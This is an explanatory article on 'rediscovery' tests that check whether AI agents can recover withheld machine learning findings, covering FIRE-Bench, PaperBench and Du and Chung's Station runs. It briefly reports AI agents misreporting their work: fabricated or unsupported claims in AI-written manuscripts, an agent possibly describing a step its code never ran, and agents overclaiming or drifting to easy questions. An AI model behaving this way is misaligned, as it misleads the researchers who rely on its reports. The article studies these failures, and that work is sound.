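# Rediscovery of held-out published machine learning findings as a test of research ability

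## What a rediscovery test is

A rediscovery test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do research. Its designers take a study people have already done, give the system the question and materials the study started from, withhold the answer, and check whether the system reaches it through its own experiments. Several groups published such tests in 2026, using machine learning studies. Owen and Bye (2026) note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and a rediscovery test is one way to measure their progress.

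Every rediscovery test has four parts. The source paper is the human study, published or not yet published, from which the designers build the test. The starting point is everything the system receives: a question, and usually data, code, models to examine and a measure of success. The held-out result is the source paper's finding or invention, which the system does not receive. The grader, a person or a program, compares the system's answer with the held-out result.

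### Agents, baselines and training data

The system under test is an agent, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. In the loop, the model writes a command, software executes it and returns the output as new text, and the model then writes its next command. An agent can therefore write a program, run it, read the error message, fix the program and read the results. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, some form of memory and a working procedure. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another.

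Machine learning results usually need a baseline, the score an existing method reaches under the same conditions. An accuracy of 70% is impressive if the usual method gets 50%, but not if it gets 69%.

A language model is trained on a large body of text that thins out and stops around some date, the knowledge cutoff. If the source paper came out before that date, the model may have learned the held-out result in training. An agent with web access may also look the result up. Both cases count as contamination, because an agent that recalls or looks up an answer has not rediscovered it. The designers therefore care a good deal about when the source paper appeared.

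### One finding turned into a test

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how well language models use long inputs. They filled a model's context, the text it receives before answering, with a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which held the answer. They varied the position of that passage and measured how often the model's output contained a correct answer. The questions were 2,655 real Google queries.

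Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with models doing best when the passage came at the very start or end and worst when it came in between. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of that time, could drop by more than 20%. When there were 20 or 30 passages and the relevant one was in the worst positions, the model scored below the 56.1% it got with no passages.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a collection of rediscovery tasks, includes one based on this study. The agent is asked how a model's accuracy in answering questions from several documents depends on the position of the relevant information. It isn't given the experimental design or the accuracy curve. It has to work out that it should ask a model the same questions repeatedly, changing only the position of that information. It also has to decide how many positions to try, write the code, collect the answers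 and state a conclusion. The grader checks this conclusion against the published finding that accuracy is highest at the first and last positions and lowest in the middle. A conclusion that accuracy declines steadily from the first position to the last would not match.

Wang and colleagues rate this task among their easiest because a simple comparison settles it. They score answers from 0 to 100, based on how much of the agent's conclusion is correct and how much of the published finding it recovers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 91.7 over three runs with a version of GPT-5. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, averaged 71.1 with GPT-5 and 57.0 with the smaller o4-mini. The o4-mini scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 40.5.

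The example also shows that a finding about language models may hold only for the models tested. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, using 20 documents and placing the relevant one in five different positions. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the best and worst position in English was 2.1 percentage points. The U-shaped curve has not disappeared from all models. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) still treats it as a problem and presents a training method to flatten it, tested on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But an agent that ran a sound experiment on GPT-5.2 would probably find a nearly flat curve, and would lose marks because the expected answer is a U. A starting point built on the original paper therefore has to specify which models to study as well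 as the question.

### Why grade against a known answer

The obvious way to test a researcher is to ask for a new finding, but it is hard to check whether the finding is true. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and several areas of physical science, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they could not vouch for the rest. Checking a claim about the physical world may also take laboratory work or a large study with human experts, as Wang and colleagues point out.

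With a known finding, most of that work is already done. The source paper reports the experiments, reviewers have examined it, and in some cases other groups have built on it. The grader only has to decide whether two answers agree. This can be hard when the answer is a paragraph of prose, but it is much less work than establishing a scientific claim from scratch.

The answer key can be wrong, though, because it comes from the source paper, and published machine learning results do not always hold up. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, cite a long replication effort by Raff (2019), which attempted 255 papers without using the authors' code and reproduced 162. A careful designer therefore checks the key first. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this for *ResearchGym*, whose tasks withhold a paper's method. They put each method back into the prepared code and reproduced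 the published scores with small deviations.

### Replication, score-raising and peer review

Researchers test agents in three other ways that resemble rediscovery. They differ in what the agent receives and what the grader can use to judge the agent's work.

| Kind of test | What the agent receives | What the grader has |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | The question and materials, without the result | The held-out result |
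| Replication | The paper, with its method and results | The paper and a standard for a faithful repeat |
| Raising a fixed score | A task, data and a measure to improve | The measure, and often the scores people have reached |
| Blind peer review | A topic, or an instruction to produce a paper | The manuscript and the reviewer's own expertise |

The best-known replication test is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Agents get 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference, each with an addendum of clarifications from its authors, and must write code from scratch that reproduces the results. They cannot use the authors' code or see the grading rubric. Each rubric, written with one of the paper's authors, breaks the replication into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. After the agent finishes, its code runs again on a fresh machine, so that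 numbers typed in by hand do not count as results. Because an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, a language model did the grading. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts.

Newer agents are better at replicating papers but still often fail. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to other disciplines. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on it but passed the 90% mark on only 13 of 93 tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents, three of them built on models anyone can download, to reproduce one central number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The strongest agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained models, but on only 12% of those released without code. An agent built on Muse Spark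 1.2 had the highest success rate on papers without code, at 15%.

Replication tests one part of what rediscovery tests. An agent that has been given *Lost in the Middle* knows to move the passage and knows what the curve should look like, so only the engineering is left. Wang and colleagues likewise say that giving an agent the full experimental specification would turn their rediscovery tasks into replication. The weak replication scores still matter here, because an agent can have the right idea and fail a rediscovery test by botching the experiment. Owen and Bye saw something similar when an agent that had been given the text of the source paper still fell short of the original score.

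Training data also affect replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), every agent did worse on more recent papers. The suggested reasons are that training data contain less about these papers and that newer experiments need more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down to the agents' limit of one hour on a single processor.

In a score-raising test, the agent knows exactly what counts as success. MLE-Bench, for instance, enters agents in 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and ranks their entries against the human leaderboards. A program can do the grading, so such tests are cheap and repeatable, and any method that raises the score earns credit. Much research has no such predefined measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of choosing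 which hypotheses to consider and deciding what evidence would settle a question. The U-shaped curve is another example, because Liu and colleagues were describing how models behave and had no score to improve.

Blind peer review is at the other extreme, because the reviewers have no known answer to compare the work with. The agent writes a paper, its developers submit it to a conference or workshop, and reviewers who do not know where it came from accept or reject it. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, wrote three manuscripts that were submitted to a 2025 workshop this way, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Reviewers' decisions are inconsistent even for human work. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of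 the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

A favourable review does not establish that a manuscript's experiments are sound, either. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a test in which an automated reviewer accepted ten of 45 AI-written manuscripts. Human reviewers then read those ten and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Kirgis and colleagues respond to these weaknesses with the shadow evaluation, in which the source paper is unpublished and its own authors grade the agent's work.

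### Findings and methods as targets

Held-out results come in two kinds. One is the empirical finding, a statement about how something behaves, such as the U-shaped curve. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) also uses empirical findings as targets, on a larger scale. In one task, agents investigate whether a game-playing program that was not designed to plan ahead forms internal plans. They receive the trained program and the game, but no web access. The grader counts how many of the source paper's 11 main findings appear in the final report with supporting evidence. Du and Chung fixed the list of findings before any agent ran.

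The other kind of target is a method that improves performance. Garikaparthi and colleagues take the code that accompanies a published paper and remove the paper's method, leaving the datasets, the baselines and the scoring scripts. The agent has to devise its own method. The baselines mark the bottom of the scale, and the published method is near the top. They call it a soft upper bound because an agent may beat it. Owen and Bye, of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a test called InnovationEval that follows the same plan, with a single technique for training language models as the target and a strong baseline for comparison.

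Findings and methods need different graders. For a finding, a person or program must judge whether the agent's statement means the same as the paper's. For a method, the grader can compare numbers, and the agent's method need not resemble the published one. This makes method targets similar to ordinary tasks of raising a score, except that the source paper proves a particular gain was possible from that starting point. An agent's failure to improve on the baseline therefore cannot be explained by a lack of room for improvement.

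### Why machine learning

An agent can carry out an entire machine learning study on a computer, without anyone preparing samples or recruiting volunteers. The experiments can also be short. Wang and colleagues admitted only papers whose core experiments run within 24 hours on modest hardware, such as a single data-centre graphics processor (the type of chip that does most machine learning work), and most of their agents finished within an hour. Garikaparthi and colleagues used tasks that run for up to a day on one such processor. Designers can therefore repeat each test several times, which is necessary when scores vary as widely as o4-mini's did.

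The field also publishes a great deal, often with data and code, and each year's conferences bring new papers that current models were not trained on. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their replication test to be rebuilt every year from new conference papers. Few papers make usable tasks, however. Garikaparthi and colleagues used automatic filtering to cut 1,387 candidates to 90, then read those and kept five. They dropped theoretical papers, papers without public code or data, and anything too expensive to run. The studies that pass such filters are small and tidy, so an agent's score on them gives little evidence about its ability to do research that needs a large training run. InnovationEval partly addresses this by giving each agent 3,000 hours of processor time.

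## Recovering one empirical finding from its research question

The *Lost in the Middle* task is one of 40 in FIRE-Bench. In each task, an agent has to recover one finding from one study. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego and Johns Hopkins University, released the collection in February 2026 and revised it in July for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The 30 core tasks all concern the behaviour of language models. The other ten come from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks, the class of programs that includes language models.

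### From a paper to a question

A paper usually answers several questions, so someone has to choose which to give the agent. Wang and colleagues choose by representing each paper as a tree. The root is the paper's broadest question, usually taken from the title or introduction. Below it are the narrower questions the authors asked in order to answer it. Each branch ends in a leaf, a fully specified experiment with its dataset, its model or method, and its measure of success. An experiment counts as a leaf only if it produced a particular figure, table or named result in the paper.

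*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one of the 30 core papers, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat patients differently by race when they write medical case reports. In the paper's tree on the Wang and colleagues project website, the root question is whether the two models show such bias and how to measure it. One of the four branches below the root covers differences in predicted costs and hospital stays, and it ends in two leaves, one for each model. The GPT-3.5 leaf contains the result that the model predicted higher costs for the white patient in 59% of comparisons between white and Black patients with the same medical condition.

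GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, draws the trees under fixed instructions to include every intermediate step, invent nothing, and mark as uncertain anything the paper leaves out. Human annotators checked a small sample of five trees and gave them average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on each of five criteria. The tree determines both the question and the result to grade against, so a mistake in it would carry over into the test.

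To build a task, Wang and colleagues choose the leaf behind one of the paper's main figures or tables, withhold it, and give the agent its parent question. Giving the agent the leaf itself would reduce the task to replication. The root would be too broad, because an agent told only to look for bias in language models could run many sensible experiments, few of which would bear on the figure used for grading. The parent question leaves the design open but keeps the agent close enough to the published experiment for a comparison. Testing only one leaf also avoids repeating every experiment in the paper.

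The agent still gets much of its information from the withheld leaf, including the datasets and the measure of success. For example, one task comes from a study of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers. The agent has to find out how self-correction affects accuracy in mathematics, commonsense reasoning and questions that need several facts. It gets three named datasets, access to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, a fixed setting for how random their output is, and a budget of 300 calls to each model. It has to score answers by exact match with the correct one. The instructions leave out how to get a model to correct itself, how many rounds to allow, what to compare the results with, and the published finding that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

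The budget limits what an agent can find. Wang and colleagues reprint one agent's report on this task, which describes an experiment with 30 questions from each dataset and two rounds of correction, or 270 calls per model. With 30 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The source paper's tree lists a fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% on the mathematics dataset, which is far too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

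The same agent also made a mistake that the budget doesn't explain. It reported that GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics rose from 63% to 97% over two rounds, and concluded that self-correction helps stronger models a lot. But the older GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 83% on its first attempt, so 63% is suspiciously low for GPT-4o. Perhaps the agent's script failed to recognise many of GPT-4o's first answers because of their format, and the rounds of correction mostly fixed the formatting. A careful researcher would have read some of the answers marked wrong before interpreting the rise.

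### Which papers qualify

Wang and colleagues searched the 2024 and 2025 papers of three leading conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, for terms such as "language model". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked out about 50 papers whose main contribution was an empirical analysis of how language models behave. Two of the authors read these and kept the ones that reported a specific, non-trivial finding supported by a figure or table. The experiments also had to use only public datasets and models and fit the 24-hour limit on modest hardware, with no large-scale training.

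The final list departs slightly from this description. Five of the 30 core papers do not come from the three conferences. Yang and colleagues published in a medical journal, *Lost in the Middle* appeared in a computational linguistics journal, and the list labels three others as preprints. The preprints matter because Wang and colleagues cite peer review as a reason to trust the published findings. Two papers on the list also introduce benchmarks, a type of paper that the automatic filter was supposed to remove.

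These filters exclude much of machine learning research, including new model architectures, new training algorithms, pure theory, and any study that trains a large model or depends on private data. The requirement for a clear finding also excludes studies with mixed or inconclusive results, which are common and much harder to grade. Most of the remaining tasks are short behavioural experiments on already trained language models. The agent writes prompts, sends them to a model and tabulates the replies, although a few tasks also require it to examine a model's internal activity. A high score on FIRE-Bench would therefore be evidence that an agent can study models, but little evidence about whether it can build better ones.

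Wang and colleagues have drawn trees for 60 other papers, on subjects such as code generation and safety. They have not run agents on these, but offer them to other groups to build new tasks from.

### Scoring a conclusion claim by claim

An agent finishes with a few paragraphs of conclusions. Wang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, as a judge to compare these with the published finding, which consists of the caption of the target figure or table and the text that discusses it. The judge splits both texts into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, such as one trend or one comparison. It then identifies which of the agent's claims follow from a published claim, and which published claims the agent has recovered. Wang and colleagues compared part of this procedure with human judgment on a sample.

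Three numbers come out of the comparison. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match a published claim. Recall is the share of published claims that the agent recovered. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the published finding splits into three claims: accuracy is high when the relevant passage comes first, high when it comes last, and lowest when it is in the middle. An agent concludes that accuracy is high when the passage comes first and falls steadily as the passage moves later. Only the first of these two claims matches a published one, so precision is 1/2. The agent has recovered one of the three published claims, so recall is 1/3. F1 is 0.4, or 40 on the 100-point scale that Wang and colleagues use.

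The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so it is hard to score well by listing many claims. An agent that listed 30 different claims to hit all three published ones would have a recall of 100 and a precision of 10, for an F1 of about 18. The measure also penalizes honest agents for true statements that go beyond the published text, since these lower precision just as false ones do. Agents are told to give conclusions at several levels of detail, which encourages such statements.

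### The scores of four agents

Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of scaffold and model, three times each on every core task. The combinations were Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, Codex with GPT-5, OpenHands with GPT-5, and OpenHands with o4-mini. The table's right-hand columns show the published F1 scores averaged by difficulty. Wang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty without using the agents' scores, based on how many parts the study has, how much work it takes to rule out other explanations, and how complicated the analysis is.

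| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1, all 30 tasks | 7 easy tasks | 12 medium tasks | 11 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 27.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 | 62.6 | 49.1 | 20.9 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 61.8 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 32.2 | 22.0 |

Most of the runs took place in August 2025, so these scores are for agents from the middle of that year. In March 2026 the leaderboard on Wang and colleagues' website still listed only these four agents, with a note that more were coming. The July revision of the paper reports the same four. Wang and colleagues say the project's code lets anyone test another agent, so the lack of newer scores is not evidence that newer agents would do equally badly.

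The order of the top two is also uncertain. Claude Code leads Codex by 4.8 points on average, but each scores higher than the other on 15 of the 30 tasks. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the task scores, is about 4.3 points, so a different set of 30 papers could have reversed the order.

Much of the uncertainty comes from variation between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. The standard deviations published with the overall averages, 23.4 for Claude Code and 25.4 for Codex, partly reflect the mix of easy and hard tasks. But the three runs of a single task also differ widely, with a standard deviation that averages about 19 points for Claude Code. On a task about whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, Claude Code's mean was 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce those figures. Someone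 who ran such an agent once, on a question with no published answer, could not tell whether the run had succeeded or failed.

Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 raised OpenHands' score by 15 points on the easy tasks and 6 on the medium ones, but only from 22.0 to 22.2 on the hard ones. With only 11 hard tasks, the lack of improvement there could be chance, although it fits Wang and colleagues' view that a stronger model alone does not fix poor experimental design.

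The scores also depend on how much of the answer the question reveals. One of the better-scoring tasks asks whether adding more model-written detail to imaginary people makes a simulated population less realistic. The published answer is yes, which the question nearly states, and the four agents scored between 58.6 and 88.6. Another task asks what language models do when they are uncertain, with no hint of which behaviours to look for or how to provoke them. Scores there ranged from 10.0 to 42.3. Wang and colleagues always take the question from the level above the target leaf, but the gap between those levels is much larger in some papers than in others.

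The average cost per task ranged from 15 cents for Codex to 84 cents for Claude Code. No agent faced a hard time limit. The runs were short because the agents treated the work as finished and stopped.

### The missing baseline in the racial-bias task

The task built on Yang and colleagues' medical study is among the hardest, with a difficulty rating of 8 out of 9. The agent has to find out whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups than for others. Claude Code scored 0 in all three runs, and so did OpenHands with GPT-5. Codex averaged 10.5. OpenHands with o4-mini had the best score, 34.2, although it was the weakest combination overall.

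Yang and colleagues started from 200 real patients described in medical journals. They removed any mention of race from each description, then inserted one of four labels: Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. From each version, GPT-3.5 wrote ten case reports, each with an expected cost and an expected number of days in hospital. Removing the original mentions first makes the comparison fair, because the label is then the only difference between versions. If the experimenter added "Black" to a description that already mentioned that the patient was Asian, the contradiction itself could change the model's prediction.

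Wang and colleagues report that every agent missed this step in every run. The agents inserted racial labels without first creating a race-free version, and their conclusions did not match the source paper's. This is Wang and colleagues' main example of a wider weakness in which agents run the obvious comparison but fail to isolate the cause.

However, an appendix to the same paper reprints a report in which an agent describes redacting racial cues from 100 patient texts before adding any label, and that agent still found no significant differences between groups. The report may come from a run that Wang and colleagues did not score, or the agent may have described a step that its code never carried out. But if the description is accurate, the missing baseline cannot explain why this agent failed to find the effect.

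The wording of the prompts could explain it. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tends to avoid giving a medical prediction when asked for one directly, so they had it complete a clinical report in nine sections, with the cost and the length of stay at the end. The agent in the appendix asked for the two numbers and a short rationale in a fixed format. Only 182 of its 500 prompts produced a usable answer, and in about 80% of the comparisons for the same patient, changing the label did not change the answer. Yang and colleagues had 4,000 responses for each pair of groups. They also used an early version of GPT-3.5-turbo (0301), and an agent working in 2025 may have used a later one that behaves differently.

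The answer key for this task is also inconsistent. In its examples of errors, the Wang and colleagues paper gives the correct conclusion as a sentence about demographic attributes and recommendations for more expensive procedures. That sentence comes word for word from the abstract of a different study, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024), which tested GPT-4 on other patient descriptions. The project website gives a finding that does fit Yang and colleagues' study, and it is unclear which text the judge model used. If it used the GPT-4 sentence, even a perfect repeat of the original experiment could have lost marks. The missing baseline is a real and instructive mistake, but the near-zero scores on this task are poor evidence of how often agents make it.

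### Planning errors and coding errors

To find out why agents failed more generally, Wang and colleagues went through the published claims that agents missed and the claims that agents made without support. For each one, a language model received the source paper, the published conclusion and the full log of the agent's work. It had to name the stage at which the error first arose, assign a type of error and point to evidence in the log. The authors then reviewed its verdicts. The website of Wang and colleagues gives the shares:

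| Stage | Typical error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an unsuitable method, or answering a different question | 73.6% |
| Implementation | Code that corrupts the results | 3.0% |
| Execution | Stopping early, or getting stuck in a loop | 5.6% |
| Drawing conclusions | Missing or misreading a pattern in sound data | 17.8% |

The four agents had similar profiles despite their different models and scaffolds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents are weak at designing experiments and drawing conclusions, not at coding.

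The figure for planning is probably too high, however. The main planning error, "method deviation", covers any case in which the agent used a different method from the human researchers and missed their finding, so even a sound design counts as an error if it differs from theirs and leads to a different answer. The instructions also tell the language model to look for planning errors before considering whether the agent misread its data. Since each claim gets only the earliest error, any later errors go unrecorded when the plan is bad. In the self-correction report, for example, the strange 63% for GPT-4o may well come from faulty code, but a reader who started with the plan would first notice the tiny samples.

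The low share for coding is easier to believe, because most runs ended with a working experiment and a set of numbers, which would have been an achievement for agents a year or two earlier. The low share also fits the scores, since agents did best on tasks that need careful programming of a straightforward comparison.

Errors in drawing conclusions can be subtle. In one *Lost in the Middle* run, the agent found that accuracy fell after the first positions but overlooked a slight recovery at the end, so it missed half of the U-shaped curve. Another agent on the same task sent GPT-3.5-turbo 4,000 prompts, 200 for each of 20 positions, and found 53% accuracy for the early positions, 43% for the middle and 45% for the late ones. The difference between middle and late positions was not statistically significant, so the agent reasonably reported only a mild rebound and a possible recency effect.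 But it had averaged the last five positions together, which would understate a recovery concentrated at the very end. Testing the last position separately, with more questions, might have shown whether accuracy recovered there.

The stronger agents' unsupported claims addressed the question more often than the weakest agent's did, but they also contradicted the published finding more often. For the weakest agent, OpenHands with o4-mini, 47.7% of unsupported claims did not address the question and 42.0% contradicted the finding. For the other three agents, between 65.5% and 70.9% were contradictions, and Wang and colleagues considered few of the claims plausible alternatives.

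### Tasks outside language-model behaviour

The core tasks all concern language models, so an agent might do well on them because it has a lot of knowledge about language models like itself. Ten additional tasks, five on models that process images and five on how neural networks learn, are a first check on whether the results carry over to other topics. Wang and colleagues ran three of the four agents on these tasks and left out Claude Code because of the cost.

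| Agent | 30 core tasks | 5 vision tasks | 5 neural network tasks | All 10 additional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 41.9 | 19.7 | 40.8 | 30.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 37.9 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 31.9 | 14.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 |

All three agents did worse on the additional tasks overall, but for Codex and for OpenHands with o4-mini the whole drop comes from the vision tasks. This may be partly because at least three of the five vision papers introduce a new benchmark, the type of study the core selection tried to avoid. The main results of such a paper are often the scores of particular models on a particular set of questions, and it is harder to turn a list of scores into one finding that an agent could reach using its own method.

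One task raises the neural network group averages of Codex and OpenHands with o4-mini. Its source paper found that different networks learn to classify the same images in much the same order. Codex scored 87.4 on this task and OpenHands with o4-mini scored 76.7. Without it, their group averages would fall to about 29 and 21. OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on the task in all three runs, and zero on two others in the group. GPT-5 is a stronger model than o4-mini and used the same scaffold, so its zero on this task is more likely due to a technical fault than a limit of its scientific ability. Its group average of 13.3 is therefore a doubtful measure of how well it does outside its home subject.

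## Recovering a whole paper's findings in long runs

Each FIRE-Bench agent looked for one finding and usually stopped within an hour. In a larger-scale test published in October 2026, Du and Chung gave a group of agents the main question of a recent paper, let them run experiments for many hours, and counted how many of the paper's main findings appeared in the group's final report. Across three papers, the agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Two other research systems, given the same questions and at least as much experiment time, recovered between 14% and 21%.

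### Six agents and a shared archive

The agents work in an environment called Station. Chung and Du first used it in *The Station* (2025) on problems with a numerical score, such as fitting 32 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports new results from Station on five mathematical problems. The rediscovery tasks are harder in one respect, because the agents have no score to measure their progress.

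A run starts with six agents and lasts 300 rounds. Three of the agents use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In each round, every agent receives an update from the environment and sends back one response, which can contain several actions. The agents have no internet access, and no human intervenes.

Each agent picks its own question, with no central program assigning work, and describes an experiment in plain language. A coding assistant, Codex with GPT-5.5, writes the code, runs it and returns a report. The agent can then submit a paper on its result to a shared archive, where an automated reviewer accepts or rejects it. Other agents can read the accepted papers and build on them. Agents can also write to each other or post on a forum.

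An ordinary agent stays for at most 150 rounds, which is half a run. Its successor uses the same model and can take over its private notes. New agents spend their first 20 rounds without access to the archive or to other agents, which makes them less likely to adopt the group's existing views. When the run ends, a separate agent that cannot run new experiments reads the records and writes a report of about 8,000 words.

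### The Supervisor and the periodic review

Without a score, agents may drift towards easy questions and then argue that these are important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. In the original Station, when the best score stopped rising, agents received an automatic message to abandon the leading method and start again from something simpler. An open question has no best score to trigger such a message. Du and Chung added two mechanisms that mostly push agents to stay with a difficult question instead.

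The first is a Supervisor, a role the GPT-5.5 agent takes once it has published a paper in the archive. After that, it cannot run experiments or publish. Every other established agent must send it a proposal explaining why a human researcher would care about the topic, and must commit to that topic for at least 60 rounds. The Supervisor's instructions are to refuse almost every request to change topic early and never to suggest topics. This leaves five of the six agents as researchers, all of them Gemini or Claude.

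The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each established agent every 50 rounds. For three turns, GPT-5.5 replaces the agent's usual model and reviews its work as an outside expert would. The system picks the review's theme at random from a pool that includes overclaiming, changing direction too quickly and busywork such as building endless diagnostic tools. Some prompts ask for a 60-round plan or new ideas, which the agent should then adopt. A Gemini or Claude agent therefore regularly gets research advice from a different model.

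### Three papers and 33 sub-discoveries

Du and Chung took their questions from three papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation in 2025 and 2026. All three are attempts to explain what happens inside neural networks or how their outputs are organised.

The game-playing program mentioned earlier comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the network has no built-in model of the game to plan with. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are small linear classifiers, on the network's internal activity at a single square. The probes could predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction.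 The predictions for all the squares together formed a plan, which improved when the network had more time to compute.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the plan. They tried to push it from a short route onto a longer one by adding the probes' vectors to its internal activity. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's path and 80.6% for a box's path. With vectors from random probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

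The second task comes from Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible opening text h and a column for every possible continuation f. Each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to f after h. Golowich and colleagues found that the table has approximately low rank. In simplified form:

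log P(f | h) ≈ φ(h) · ψ(f)

Here φ(h) and ψ(f) are lists of numbers that are short compared with the size of the table. If the list for a target text h* is a weighted sum of the lists for other texts, φ(h*) = Σ cᵢ φ(hᵢ), then the same weights predict the model's output for every continuation:

log P(f | h*) ≈ Σ cᵢ log P(f | hᵢ)

Golowich and colleagues confirmed that such weights carry over even to nonsense continuations. They also used these weights to generate a coherent continuation of a prompt while querying the model only on unrelated prompts. The agents in Station received a trained language model and tools for analysing its outputs.

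In the third task, the agents had to train the networks themselves. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Their networks had to repeat each input after a delay of k steps. In a linear network, the hidden state follows

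hₜ = Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁

so an input from s steps ago still contributes WₕˢWₓxₜ₋ₛ. In the trained networks each multiplication by Wₕ tends to shrink this trace, and old inputs fade gradually. A nonlinear network that sets negative values to zero at every step can do something else: it can move an outdated trace into negative territory, where the next step erases it. Sharma and colleagues also found that a network short of capacity keeps its most useful inputs for the whole delay and drops the others entirely.

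Du and Chung fixed their lists of sub-discoveries in advance, with 11 for the planning paper, 12 for the low-rank paper and 10 for the memory paper. GPT-5.5 judges which of these a final report has recovered, and its judgments closely matched a human expert's on a small sample. Each run's score is the average of nine judgments, three for each of three reports written from the run. Unlike the F1 score in FIRE-Bench, this score isn't lowered by additional claims.

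The sub-discoveries are not independent. Four items on the planning list cover internal representations of future moves, predictions several steps ahead, the presence of these in a certain type of layer, and a probe that reads only a small area. One well-chosen experiment can satisfy all four. On the low-rank list, two items require weights fitted on one dataset to work on another without refitting. A system that finds the right experiment therefore gains several points at once, which widens the gap between systems.

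### Recovery on the three tasks

The comparison systems were three versions of AI Scientist-v2, each using a different model, and Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one GPT-5.5 agent delegates work to others. Every system ran three times on each task. The table shows the mean percentage of sub-discoveries recovered, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| System | Planning | Low-rank structure | Memory in recurrent networks | Mean |
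|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 rounds | 75.8 (71.7–80.8) | 70.4 (59.3–83.3) | 41.9 (35.6–47.8) | 62.7 |
| Station, first 100 rounds | 72.4 (62.6–78.8) | 70.4 (63.0–81.5) | 40.7 (21.1–51.1) | 61.2 |
| AI Scientist-v2, Gemini | 18.2 (0–27.3) | 32.4 (30.6–33.3) | 11.1 (0–23.3) | 20.6 |
| AI Scientist-v2, Claude | 19.2 (18.2–21.2) | 32.4 (27.8–38.9) | 0 | 17.2 |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1 (0–9.1) | 33.3 (33.3–33.3) | 6.7 (0–20.0) | 15.4 |
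| AI Scientist-v2, GPT | 6.1 (3.0–9.1) | 37.0 (36.1–38.9) | 0 | 14.4 |

On every task, the worst full Station run beat the best run of any other system. That lead is too large to be chance variation between runs, even with only three runs.

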